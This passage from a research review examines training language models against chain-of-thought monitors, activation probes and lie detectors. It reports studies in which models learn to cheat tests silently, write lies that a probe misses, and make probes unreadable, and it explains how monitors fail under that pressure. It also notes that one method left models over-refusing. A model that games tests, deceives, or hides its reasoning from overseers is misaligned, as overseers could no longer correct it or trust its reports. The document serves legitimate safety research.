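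In a hypothetical example, a coding model can either try to solve a problem or cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. An honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. Passing earns 1 point. The table shows the average reward when the reasoning isn't scored, when reasoning that mentions a cheat loses 0.8 points, and when reasoning that accurately describes the program earns an extra 0.8 points.

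| Behaviour | Tests only | Penalty for mentioning a cheat | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Cheating openly | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cheating silently | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty conflicts with the test reward, because the most rewarding program requires thoughts that the penalty discourages. Silent cheating, however, earns the test reward and avoids the penalty. The accuracy bonus is aligned with the test reward and makes open cheating the best strategy. The model still cheats, but a monitor can see it. A reward for writing in complete English sentences would be roughly orthogonal to the test reward, because all three behaviours could earn it equally.

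If the developers add a hidden test that the cheat always fails, cheating no longer earns the point for passing. Honest work then has the highest reward in every column, and the penalty no longer conflicts with the tests. The classification therefore depends on which loopholes the tests contain, and developers often don't know about those loopholes before training.

The result also depends on what the monitor can see. Josh Levy, commenting on OpenAI's 2025 experiment, pointed out that its monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, which made hiding the intent the easiest response. If a monitor in the example could also read the program and recognise the cheat, it would also penalise silent cheating, which would then earn 0.2, less than an honest attempt.

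An accuracy bonus is hard to build because grading it requires knowing what produced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) solves this by adding an intervention to the prompt that could push the model towards a particular outcome. The model earns 4 points if its answer matches that outcome and its reasoning openly cites the intervention as a reason. It loses 2 points if it does only one of these, and gets 0 if it does neither. This rewards disclosure, but it also rewards following the intervention openly more than ignoring it. If the intervention were a misleading hint, the reward on its own would teach the model to be easily influenced and to disclose the influence.

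Daniel Kokotajlo drew a simpler rule from OpenAI's results. He thinks rewarding the process and rewarding the outcome are each fine alone, but developers shouldn't mix them. In the coding example, a pure process reward would come from a teacher that approves or rejects the model's reasoning, with no reward for passing the tests. Cheating would then earn the model nothing, so training wouldn't push it to hide cheating. Kokotajlo objects that this approach wouldn't be competitive, because the model only learns to imitate its teacher. A pure outcome reward would produce plenty of cheating, but he expected developers to see it in the reasoning, with some caveats about much smarter models. Mixing the two gives the rewards in the table's penalty column, where cheating without revealing it in the reasoning earns the most.

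Kokotajlo accepted two points from a commenter who questioned his remarks on process rewards. The first is that a model trained to write what a teacher approves of can surpass the teacher, since judging good work is easier than producing it. The second is that a process reward is safe only if training reinforces each step independently of later ones. Otherwise the model can use one step to make approval of the next more likely.

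The later experiments are evidence against both halves of Kokotajlo's rule. Anwar and colleagues found that training with a pure outcome reward could leave cheating hidden from a reasoning monitor, and that a suitable mixture of rewards could prevent this. The rule is still a sensible default for developers who don't know which loopholes their tests contain, because Kaufmann and colleagues' classification is of little use to them.

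### Training on reasoning by accident

A developer can accept the convention and still break it through a software error. The error that Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

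Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the largest error. If an error affects 8% of inputs, a sample of 100 includes at least one affected input more than 99.9% of the time. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is about 1%. Developers can look for rare errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple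 of person-weeks to set up.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors, scanned its past training runs and found that some of its graders had access to the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that this probably did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training.

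The reviewer mostly agreed, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in every 1,000 affected episodes, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader lowered the model's score each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and the general measure wouldn't change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such evidence. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject.

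Redwood also warns against focusing too much on these accidents, because ordinary training on outputs may affect the reasoning more. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answering, so training on answers in effect also trains the reasoning.

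### The case for one character throughout

Some researchers think a model may benefit from reasoning and answering in the same voice. nostalgebraist has observed that the reasoning of OpenAI's models often reads like a detached planner deciding what the assistant ought to say, whereas Claude's reads as if the assistant were thinking. *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* argues that this difference could affect what training reinforces. Rewarding a planner for predicting what a good assistant would do strengthens its ability to predict good behaviour, while rewarding an assistant that does the right thing for its own good reasons strengthens those reasons. Training the reasoning and the answer to show the same character might therefore make that character more robust.

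The essay doesn't recommend rewarding models for reasoning in character, but predicts that laboratories that rely on character training will be tempted to do it. OpenAI staff told its author that they didn't think the reasoning had to stay in character, because GPT models already have a fairly robust character. He replied that Claude's seems more robust, and that future models will need much more robust characters than current ones. But he acknowledged that Anthropic may just be better at character training, so the comparison is weak evidence. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without these rewards, then compare how they behave in unfamiliar situations and how well monitors can read their reasoning.

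Developers could instead train the character only on answers written without reasoning, and hope it carries over to the reasoning. The essay's author doubts this will work, because OpenAI probably does something similar and its models' reasoning shows little sign of the character. If the character did carry over completely, it would change the reasoning a great deal, which raises the same worries as training the reasoning directly.

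Rewarding a model for reasoning in character is riskiest when the tests have loopholes. An honest assistant wouldn't write "Let's hack", so rewarding a model for sounding honest has much the same effect as penalising it for mentioning a cheat. Both favour a model that cheats without saying so. Developers who want a consistent character would need to close the loopholes first, or keep a detector that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

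## Using a model's internals in training

A probe on a model's activations can pick up cheating that the written reasoning leaves out, which makes it a tempting source of training signal. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several ways to use one. Developers can:

- add the probe's score to the loss and let gradients flow through the probe
- subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning, without gradients through the probe
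- change the activations themselves during training, by adding a concept's direction or removing it
- do any of these while regularly retraining the probe on the changing model

### Gradients through the probe

Putting the score in the loss puts the most optimization pressure on the detector, because training can then change the activations directly. Suppose a logistic probe reads two activations $a$ with coefficients $w = (3, 4)$ and gives a response a score of 0.9. Subtracting $0.1w$ from the activations changes $w \cdot a$ by $-0.1 \times (3^2 + 4^2) = -2.5$, which lowers the score to about 0.42, even though the wording of the response can stay the same.

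If the probe's score is used only in the reward, training has to find lower-scoring responses by trial and error. One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that this would be worse than training with gradients through the probe, because the model might learn to evade many probes, while gradients through one probe would mostly break that probe.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared the two methods in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A model with 9 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could learn a pattern in the prompts that revealed the target, or open a file that its instructions told it not to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score, with or without gradients,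 nearly eliminated opening the file, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%.

Training with gradients reduced the probe's accuracy much more than training without them. After 150 updates with gradients, its accuracy at recognising forbidden file access had fallen from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Without gradients, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 97% or 98% with either method. The researchers measured these accuracies on cheating attempts by the original model, so the results show that a new probe could still detect the old cheats from the trained models' internals, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of cheating.

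The better behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened it in 30% of attempts, and the model from ordinary training opened it in 99%. Models trained with any of the penalties opened it in at most 0.4%, although none had trained on chess.

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two chat models to stop helping with harmful requests. At first, the probe ranked a harmful answer above a safe one 87% of the time. Within 50 updates using the probe's gradients, this rate fell to between 58% and 64%. When the same probe served only as a reward, the rate stayed between 84% and 86%. In a longer run with gradients, the original probe's rate fell to 30%, so it usually rated the safe answer as more harmful. New probes still worked about as well as the original had at the start.

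To check that the gradients were responsible, the researchers took a training method that had left the probe mostly intact and added only a penalty with gradients through the probe. The probe's score on the same test fell from 82% to 67% for one model and from 84% to 74% for the other. This is good evidence against the commenter's guess, at least for small models, though the researchers ran each harmfulness setting only once.

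However, a working probe doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The best rewards in this experiment reduced harmful answers much more than training through the probe did, but they also made the models refuse safe requests more often. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising lectures or repeated refusals, which score low for harm but are of little use.

### Retraining the probe

If the probe stays fixed, training can move the relevant information to another direction in the model's activations, where the probe misses it. Developers can still detect it by fitting a new probe after training. Retraining the probe during training lets it find the information each time it moves. Nanda expects this to make the method more effective, but he is also more worried about it, because the model may end up with representations that no probe can easily read.

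Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if a model has moved its representation once and a new probe can still read it, the next move will probably be readable too, so each retraining is about as risky as the first. Nanda replied that repeating the risk is what makes it dangerous, since training now puts pressure on whether probes can read the representation at all. Both can be right. If every round had a 5% chance of producing an unreadable representation, no round would be riskier than the one before, but the chance of having lost readability would reach 64% after 20 rounds.

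Fel and colleagues trained an image network to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. When they penalised one fixed direction in the network's internals, the background information shifted to a new direction. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, the penalty followed these shifts, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

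With regular recomputing, some versions of the penalty made the network stop representing the background in its last layer, so that even a more flexible, nonlinear probe could not find it. In a middle layer, a technique that erases whatever a linear probe could read brought linear probes close to chance, but left the information in a form that a nonlinear probe could read. The nonlinear probe still ranked the backgrounds correctly more than 98% of the time, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

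So the outcome Nanda fears can happen, but it did not happen in the harmfulness experiment. The researchers refitted the training probe after each of 50 updates, and a fresh linear probe still worked. Frontier training runs are far longer, so a small risk per update would have more time to add up.

### Changing what the model learns

Some methods avoid punishing a signal and try to change which lesson the model takes from its data. One is concept ablation fine-tuning, the CAFT method that Nanda worked on. If $v$ is the unwanted concept's direction, with length 1, the later layers receive

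$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

With $a = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the later layers receive $(3, 0)$. The model can no longer use the concept for the task, at least along that direction, so training has to reduce the loss in some other way.

Fel and colleagues derived when such a removal fails, using a simple linear network with a fixed projection. The old representation of the concept stays frozen, because no gradient reaches it. A new one grows in the remaining directions at a rate proportional to

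$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_c]$$

where $x_c$ is the concept's value in an example and $\delta$ is the network's error on it. If the concept would correct the remaining errors, this average is not zero and training starts to rebuild the concept at once. If the network can already do the task without the concept, the errors have nothing to do with it and the pressure disappears. This puts Nanda's point about the easier path into mathematical form, and it suggests that ablation should work best where an acceptable way of doing the task is within the model's reach.

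Steering during training adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations. Because the vector already supplies the trait found in the training data, training should change the weights less to produce it. Developers then remove the vector before deploying the model.

Goodfire has a more ambitious plan, which it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate-speak, and so learns both maths and pirate-speak. Interpretability tools could split each training update into labelled parts, and a developer, or another model following written principles, could keep the maths and discard the pirate-speak. The essay acknowledges that just deleting the pirate-speak part from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn it. It says better algorithms exist but doesn't explain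 them, and describes the guiding principle as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradients).

The example the essay describes is less novel. The reward comes from a probe that detects false claims by reading a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) sets out this approach for tasks that have no quick automatic check. According to Goodfire, the method reduced false claims and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could also detect false claims in the trained model. Goodfire suggests using fast interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It admits that both sets may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, in which case the same change could defeat both.

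Fel and colleagues ran a better test of shaping what a model learns. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user pushes back. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This stage makes the open model OLMo 3 much more sycophantic, yet a language-model judge found sycophancy in under 1% of the training answers. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped, presumably because the model learned sycophancy from the data as a whole.

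The researchers therefore left the data alone and penalised the model's use of the concept:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla s \cdot v)\,(a \cdot v)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and $v$ is the direction for sycophancy. The first factor is how much $s$ responds to that direction, and the second is how much of the direction the activations contain. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the model kept the other gains from DPO. The original probe's ability to rank sycophantic answers above others fell only from 98% to 93%, and a new linear probe still separated the two groups perfectly.

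A weakness of the formula is that the penalty is zero both when the model stops using the concept and when it stops representing the concept along $v$. Only the second outcome harms a detector. Some of the penalties in the bird experiment produced it, so developers who use this method need to check which outcome they got.

### A lie detector in preference training

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences the labels for ordinary preference training. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each conversation has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question about one or more of them, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the conversations to train the lie detector, which is a probe, 5% for the final evaluation, and the rest for preference training.

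The set-up represents a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless something alerts them. Expensive labellers check the facts and reject the lie. The probe reads the answers, and any answer it flags goes to an expensive labeller. Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers according to the rewards in the scheme: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. They rarely preferred a detected one. (The paper puts this at about 5%, though its own formula gives 12%.)

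The probe affected only these labels. It read the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by changing the wording of its answers. This makes the experiment a fairly mild case of training on internals.

Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. Training then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

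With GRPO, how often the trained models lied depended on the probe's true positive rate. A model trained with a probe that caught 95% of the lies in the dataset lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a probe that caught 57% lied in 93%. Lying rose sharply when the true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, and below that range the models lied more than 85% of the time.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If the probe caught lies at random, lying would be unprofitable above a true positive rate of one third, and at 70% a lie would earn $2 - 3 \times 0.7 = -0.1$ on average. But a model can learn which lies the probe misses.

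If 70% of the lies in the data are blunt denials, which the probe always catches, and 30% are vague half-truths, which it always misses, the probe's true positive rate on the data is 70%. But if the model ends up telling only half-truths, the probe's true positive rate on the model's lies is zero. The one-third threshold still holds, but it applies to the rate on the lies the model ends up telling, not the rate the developer measured on the data.

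The reward model needs examples of undetected lies to learn what gets past the probe, and a better probe leaves fewer of them. Among 58,500 training conversations, a probe that catches 57% of the lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. Consistent with this, Cundy and Gleave found that a stronger reward model, with direct access to the assigned rewards, generally led to more lying at the same true positive rate. A more capable system might therefore need a better detector to stay honest.

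DPO produced far fewer lies, under 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. With a probe that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers. At that detection rate, the lie would have been the preferred answer in about 17% to 23% of labelled pairs, depending on which figure for detected lies is right. DPO seems to have taught the model roughly how often labellers preferred lies, but little about which lies escaped the probe. During DPO, the model doesn't generate new answers and have them scored, so it has less chance to discover which lies the probe misses. However, DPO usually gives weaker results than methods like GRPO.

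### What the KL penalty did

The KL penalty mattered a lot for GRPO when the probe was mediocre. When the probe's true positive rate was about 70% and the penalty was weak ($\beta$ below 0.05), about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As $\beta$ rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 90%, changing the penalty made much less difference, and for DPO it made no clear difference.

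For example, suppose the reference model almost always answers truthfully and writes lies that escape the probe 1% of the time. A model that switches entirely to those lies gains 1 point of reward per answer, but it moves away from the reference by $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46 points, so lying earns more reward overall. At $\beta = 0.3$ the penalty is 1.38 points, so staying truthful earns more. A given $\beta$ protects more when undetected lies are rarer in the reference model.

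*The Obfuscation Atlas* (FAR.AI, 2026) tested a range of penalty strengths and likewise produced both honest and evasive models. Honest models appeared when the KL and detector penalties were strong enough. However, Cundy and Gleave note that developers of modern reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties, so this safeguard may not be practical where it matters most.

In one variant of the experiment, the researchers penalised every answer the probe flagged instead of sending it to an expensive labeller. This would save about 48,600 labels in a typical case, and the results were similar up to a true positive rate of about 90%. Above that, lying seemed to increase again. A probe set to catch nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers, and these false alarms may have taught the reward model more about what the probe reacts to. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

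Cundy and Gleave list several limits. They used one dataset, which doesn't measure how useful an answer is apart from its truth. Their simulated labellers followed a fixed rule. The lies in training resembled those in the final test, which real developers can't count on. The starting models had already been trained to be honest. Results showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Probes get somewhat more accurate in larger models, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The exact threshold of 70% to 75% therefore shouldn't guide decisions. The broader finding is more likely to apply elsewhere: training with a detector accurate enough that lying should lower a model's expected reward can still produce a model that lies.

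### Low readings and high rates of cheating

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows that training a model against a monitor can lower the monitor's readings without providing much evidence that the model's behavior is under control. Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, with a reward that depended on one test the model could see. They counted a program as a hack if it passed that test but failed a hidden one.

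Before training, they tested four monitors on 256 saved responses, half of them hacks. They dropped a language-model judge because it did no better than chance. The other three passed, ranking a hack above an honest response between 73% and 78% of the time. One of these was an activation probe. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since hacks in this task tended to come from early decisions. One of them checked five points in the reasoning, and the other only one.

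Each monitor then served as a penalty in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The table shows the share of final responses that were hacks. Without a monitor, the share was 98%.

| Monitor used in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early decision, five points | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early decision, one point | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Activation probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |

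In all six runs with the early-decision monitors, the median reading at the end was zero, so it could not be used to distinguish the run with 9% hacks from the run with 94%. The average readings were no more useful. For the monitor that checked one point, the average was lowest in the run with the most hacking.

The probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the last token of the program, but the training software read it at a later position, after a short question and answer about truthfulness that the software added. The score there was around one in a billion from the first recorded step, so the penalty was close to nothing and the model trained almost as if there were no monitor. These three runs therefore can't show whether a working probe would have reduced hacking. An engineering mistake can leave a detector that passed its test with no effect in training,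 but checking the spread of scores in the first few steps would probably reveal the mistake.

Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same reading can accompany very different behaviour, but too few to show how often this happens or which monitor is better. All the runs also used a very weak KL penalty, a setting in which hacking and evasion are common. Even so, only the hidden tests revealed that the runs had ended differently. Developers of a real model would usually have one run, and its monitor reading would not warn them that a different seed could have led to different behaviour.

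### When a probe stops working

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a reason a deception probe might fail on a trained model, besides the obvious ones that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. In a simple game, a model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
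|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who fits a probe only on conversations with allies can't tell whether the probe detects the secret value or the required answer, because the two always match in those conversations. With rivals, they are always opposite, so a probe that detects the required answer will look like a truth probe that fails badly, even if the truth is still clearly encoded in the activations.

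Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, a probe fitted on conversations with allies ranked the secret values correctly 0.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation ranked them correctly every time, using the same activations. A result far below chance therefore suggests that the probe may be measuring something else, and does not establish that the information is gone.

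Refitting a probe can also create a false impression of change. Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama model 14 variants of its prompt, without changing its weights. Probes refitted on allies for each variant scored from 8% to 100% with rivals, whereas one frozen probe stayed between 87.5% and 100%. On one variant, the refitted probe scored 8% with rivals and the frozen one 98.6%, although both scored 100% with allies. Frozen probes aren't always better, though, so developers learn more from reporting both. When models had to infer the secret value from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, a frozen probe fell to 28% on one model, while refitted ones reached 100%.

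The game is much simpler than real deception. In the main experiments, the prompt contains the secret value, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. That probe was also trained on about twice as many examples as the one that failed. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity caused the probe failures that Taufeeque and colleagues saw in coding models.

Probes can also fail because their scores shift past the threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from given facts. In ten runs, the model learned to claim this almost regardless of the truth. A probe fitted before training still ranked true cases above false ones 92% to 99% of the time. But the false cases now scored higher than before, and the probe, with its old threshold, classified 55%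 to 98% of them as true. Resetting the threshold might have fixed the probe.

In other cases, some of the information may be lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the information had faded, or that it had taken a form this kind of probe can't read.

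A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the direction that revealed the secret value, at most 2 of 1,000 lies became truthful answers.

In most of these experiments, fitting a new probe solved the problem, which is encouraging for developers who want to train on internals. But the researchers were able to fit these probes because they knew which answers were lies. Jayabahu's successful probe needed labelled examples of the model deceiving a rival, and a developer whose model has learned to deceive without getting caught won't have such examples.

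## Training on a detector or selecting with it

Developers who fear that training against a detector will ruin it can instead use it only to accept or reject finished models. The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two uses have very different results, even though both end with a model that passes. He was answering the view that a company whose detector finds misalignment can only pause AI development, which he considers implausible, or train against the detector, which he considers doomed to fail.

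### Discarding models that fail

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells MacDermott's example of a company with a list of ideas for training an aligned model. Only 10% of the ideas work. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. It picks an idea at random, uses it to train a model, and tests the model after training. If the model fails, the company discards it and picks another idea.

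In 1,000 such runs, 100 models would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Of the aligned models, 90 would pass, and so would 90 of the misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore equally likely to be either:

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Selection has raised the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%. Since 180 of the 1,000 models pass, the company needs 1/0.18 runs on average, or about 5.6, to get a model that passes.

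Now suppose the company adds a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, another misaligned model with nearly the same weights passes, and likewise for aligned models. Gradient descent can then avoid the penalty by changing the weights slightly, without changing the model's aims. The 810 misaligned models and 10 aligned models that would have failed now pass. All 1,000 models pass, but still only 100 are aligned.

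The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, as long as each run is an independent draw from the list. The 10% figure is a conjecture about gradient descent, and MacDermott says only that it is probably right, because nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path training takes. He is more confident that the company can't just apply Bayes' rule to the penalised models with the old error rates, because those rates are for models that weren't trained to pass.

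He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for one by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops people in the street until someone can translate it, and that person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test, so the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate the sentence and collects the money. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street. Training with a penalty works like the poster, except that gradient descent finds a way to pass and the model doesn't need to know about the test.

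Random resampling can pick a model that happens to fool the test, but it doesn't train a model to fool it. MacDermott concludes that Goodhart's law doesn't apply to this use of a measure.

### What a penalty does to the weights

The pessimistic figure depends on the assumption that a penalty moves a model to the nearest point in weight space that passes the detector. A reply to MacDermott objects that distance alone doesn't determine which model training produces, because the rest of the loss also differs between models.

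In the reply's example, the penalty is worth 1 unit of loss. If the rest of the loss gives misaligned models that fail the test a 10-unit advantage over those that pass, the penalty is too weak to change much. If those that pass have the 10-unit advantage, the penalty also changes little, because most misaligned models would have passed anyway. The penalty does most harm when the rest of the loss is about the same for both. For instance, a coding model may earn the same reward whether it deletes a failing test openly or buries the deletion in a large code clean-up. Even a small penalty on open deletion could then teach it to bury the deletion. The penalty's effect also depends on whether an aligned model is close to the current one, which may differ between the start and end of training.

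One can also think of training as a random draw from all the weight settings that meet the training criterion. On this view, a penalty rules out the models that fail and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged, so penalising and resampling would both give 50% in MacDermott's example.

Some evidence for this view comes from ordinary networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which works on random batches of data. The paper estimated how often SGD arrived at a particular function and compared this with the function's probability under Bayes' rule, given that the function fits the training data. The two probabilities correlated well, and the paper concludes that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler.

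*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose weights are redrawn at random until they fit the training data. It proves that these networks generalise worse as they get wider, in a setting where gradient descent provably does better, and that they generalise better as they get deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds in experiments on binary networks that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training data grows.

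None of these studies penalised a model for failing an alignment test. They concern networks that learn to fit data, whereas a company that responds to an alarm often starts from a model that is already trained. Further training then seems more likely to change that model just enough to pass than to produce a random draw from all the models that would pass. A random draw is more plausible if the company restarts from random weights and applies the penalty throughout. Even then, the comparison may fail if training has what Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls high path dependence, where different runs can produce very different models.

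### When resampling works badly

Selection can only find good models if the training ideas produce some. MacDermott accepts that his numbers may be too optimistic. If only 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the detector as misaligned ones, then passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance.

He suggests that several decent detectors together could be as useful as one very good one. If their errors were independent, seven tests that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 128, turning odds of 1:99 into slightly better than even. But independent errors are hard to arrange, because seven probes trained on the same examples of lying could easily miss the same lies.

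A commenter on MacDermott's post raised a different problem, which is that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, since many of them may work if alignment is easy and perhaps none will if it is hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Each run still has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, but the company learns something about all its ideas whenever a model fails.

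| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% |

Averaged over all cases, resampling until a model passes gives 10%, the same as MacDermott's pessimistic figure for the penalty. If no idea works, the company keeps resampling until a misaligned model passes.

In an intermediate case, where there is an even chance that either no idea works or each idea independently works 20% of the time, resampling gives an aligned model about 35% of the time. MacDermott replied to the commenter that testing only matters when some but not all of the ideas work, and that he doubts all of them would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

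A company should trust a pass on the tenth attempt less than a pass on the first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge's response to Wentworth, which compares repeated attempts to the multiple comparisons problem in statistics, where someone who runs enough tests will eventually get a positive result by luck. If every model is misaligned and each has a 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one pass. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 10% across 20 attempts, each misaligned model can have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. Millidge proposes examining a model more closely the more rounds of fine-tuning it has been through. He also proposes holding back some data or interpretability tools and stopping the whole process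 if they indicate a problem.

Real developers also choose their next idea based on which models did well, rather than drawing ideas at random, as MacDermott acknowledges. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that this creates indirect pressure against a monitor even if nobody trains on it. When developers patch the problems that the monitor finds, or use its results to choose training methods and designs, they favour kinds of misalignment that it misses.

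Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, built a toy model of repeated selection. Each simulated AI model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with better test scores were more likely to have descendants, which inherited their beliefs. In one version, the beliefs came from three clusters:

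| Cluster | Average test score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 |

When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Eicher counted any belief with a positive test score and a negative true value as deceptive, which must include some beliefs from the neutral cluster, so the real increase was smaller than the difference between these two figures. The result also depends heavily on the set-up, because benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average. The test therefore removed mostly neutral beliefs, and the other two kinds replaced them.

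The simulation is more relevant to companies that build each model from the last one that passed. In MacDermott's example, each run is independent of the others, so a blind spot in the test affects the result only once. When each model inherits from the last, beliefs that exploit the blind spot can spread over generations. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when Eicher combined random changes to beliefs with better evaluators and tests that adapted over time.

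MacDermott answers such worries by pointing to practical experience. Machine-learning teams routinely adjust their methods to improve results on validation data, which they keep out of training. They can overfit this data, but much less than the training data. It is reasonable to expect the same of alignment tests, because a pass or a fail gives the developer at most one bit of information, while a gradient gives a direction for every weight in the model. Discarding twenty runs therefore provides far less information about how to fool a test than a few steps of training on it.

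### How training changes both the odds and the test

The reply to MacDermott argues that a developer may do better by training on a detector even if this makes it useless as a test. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

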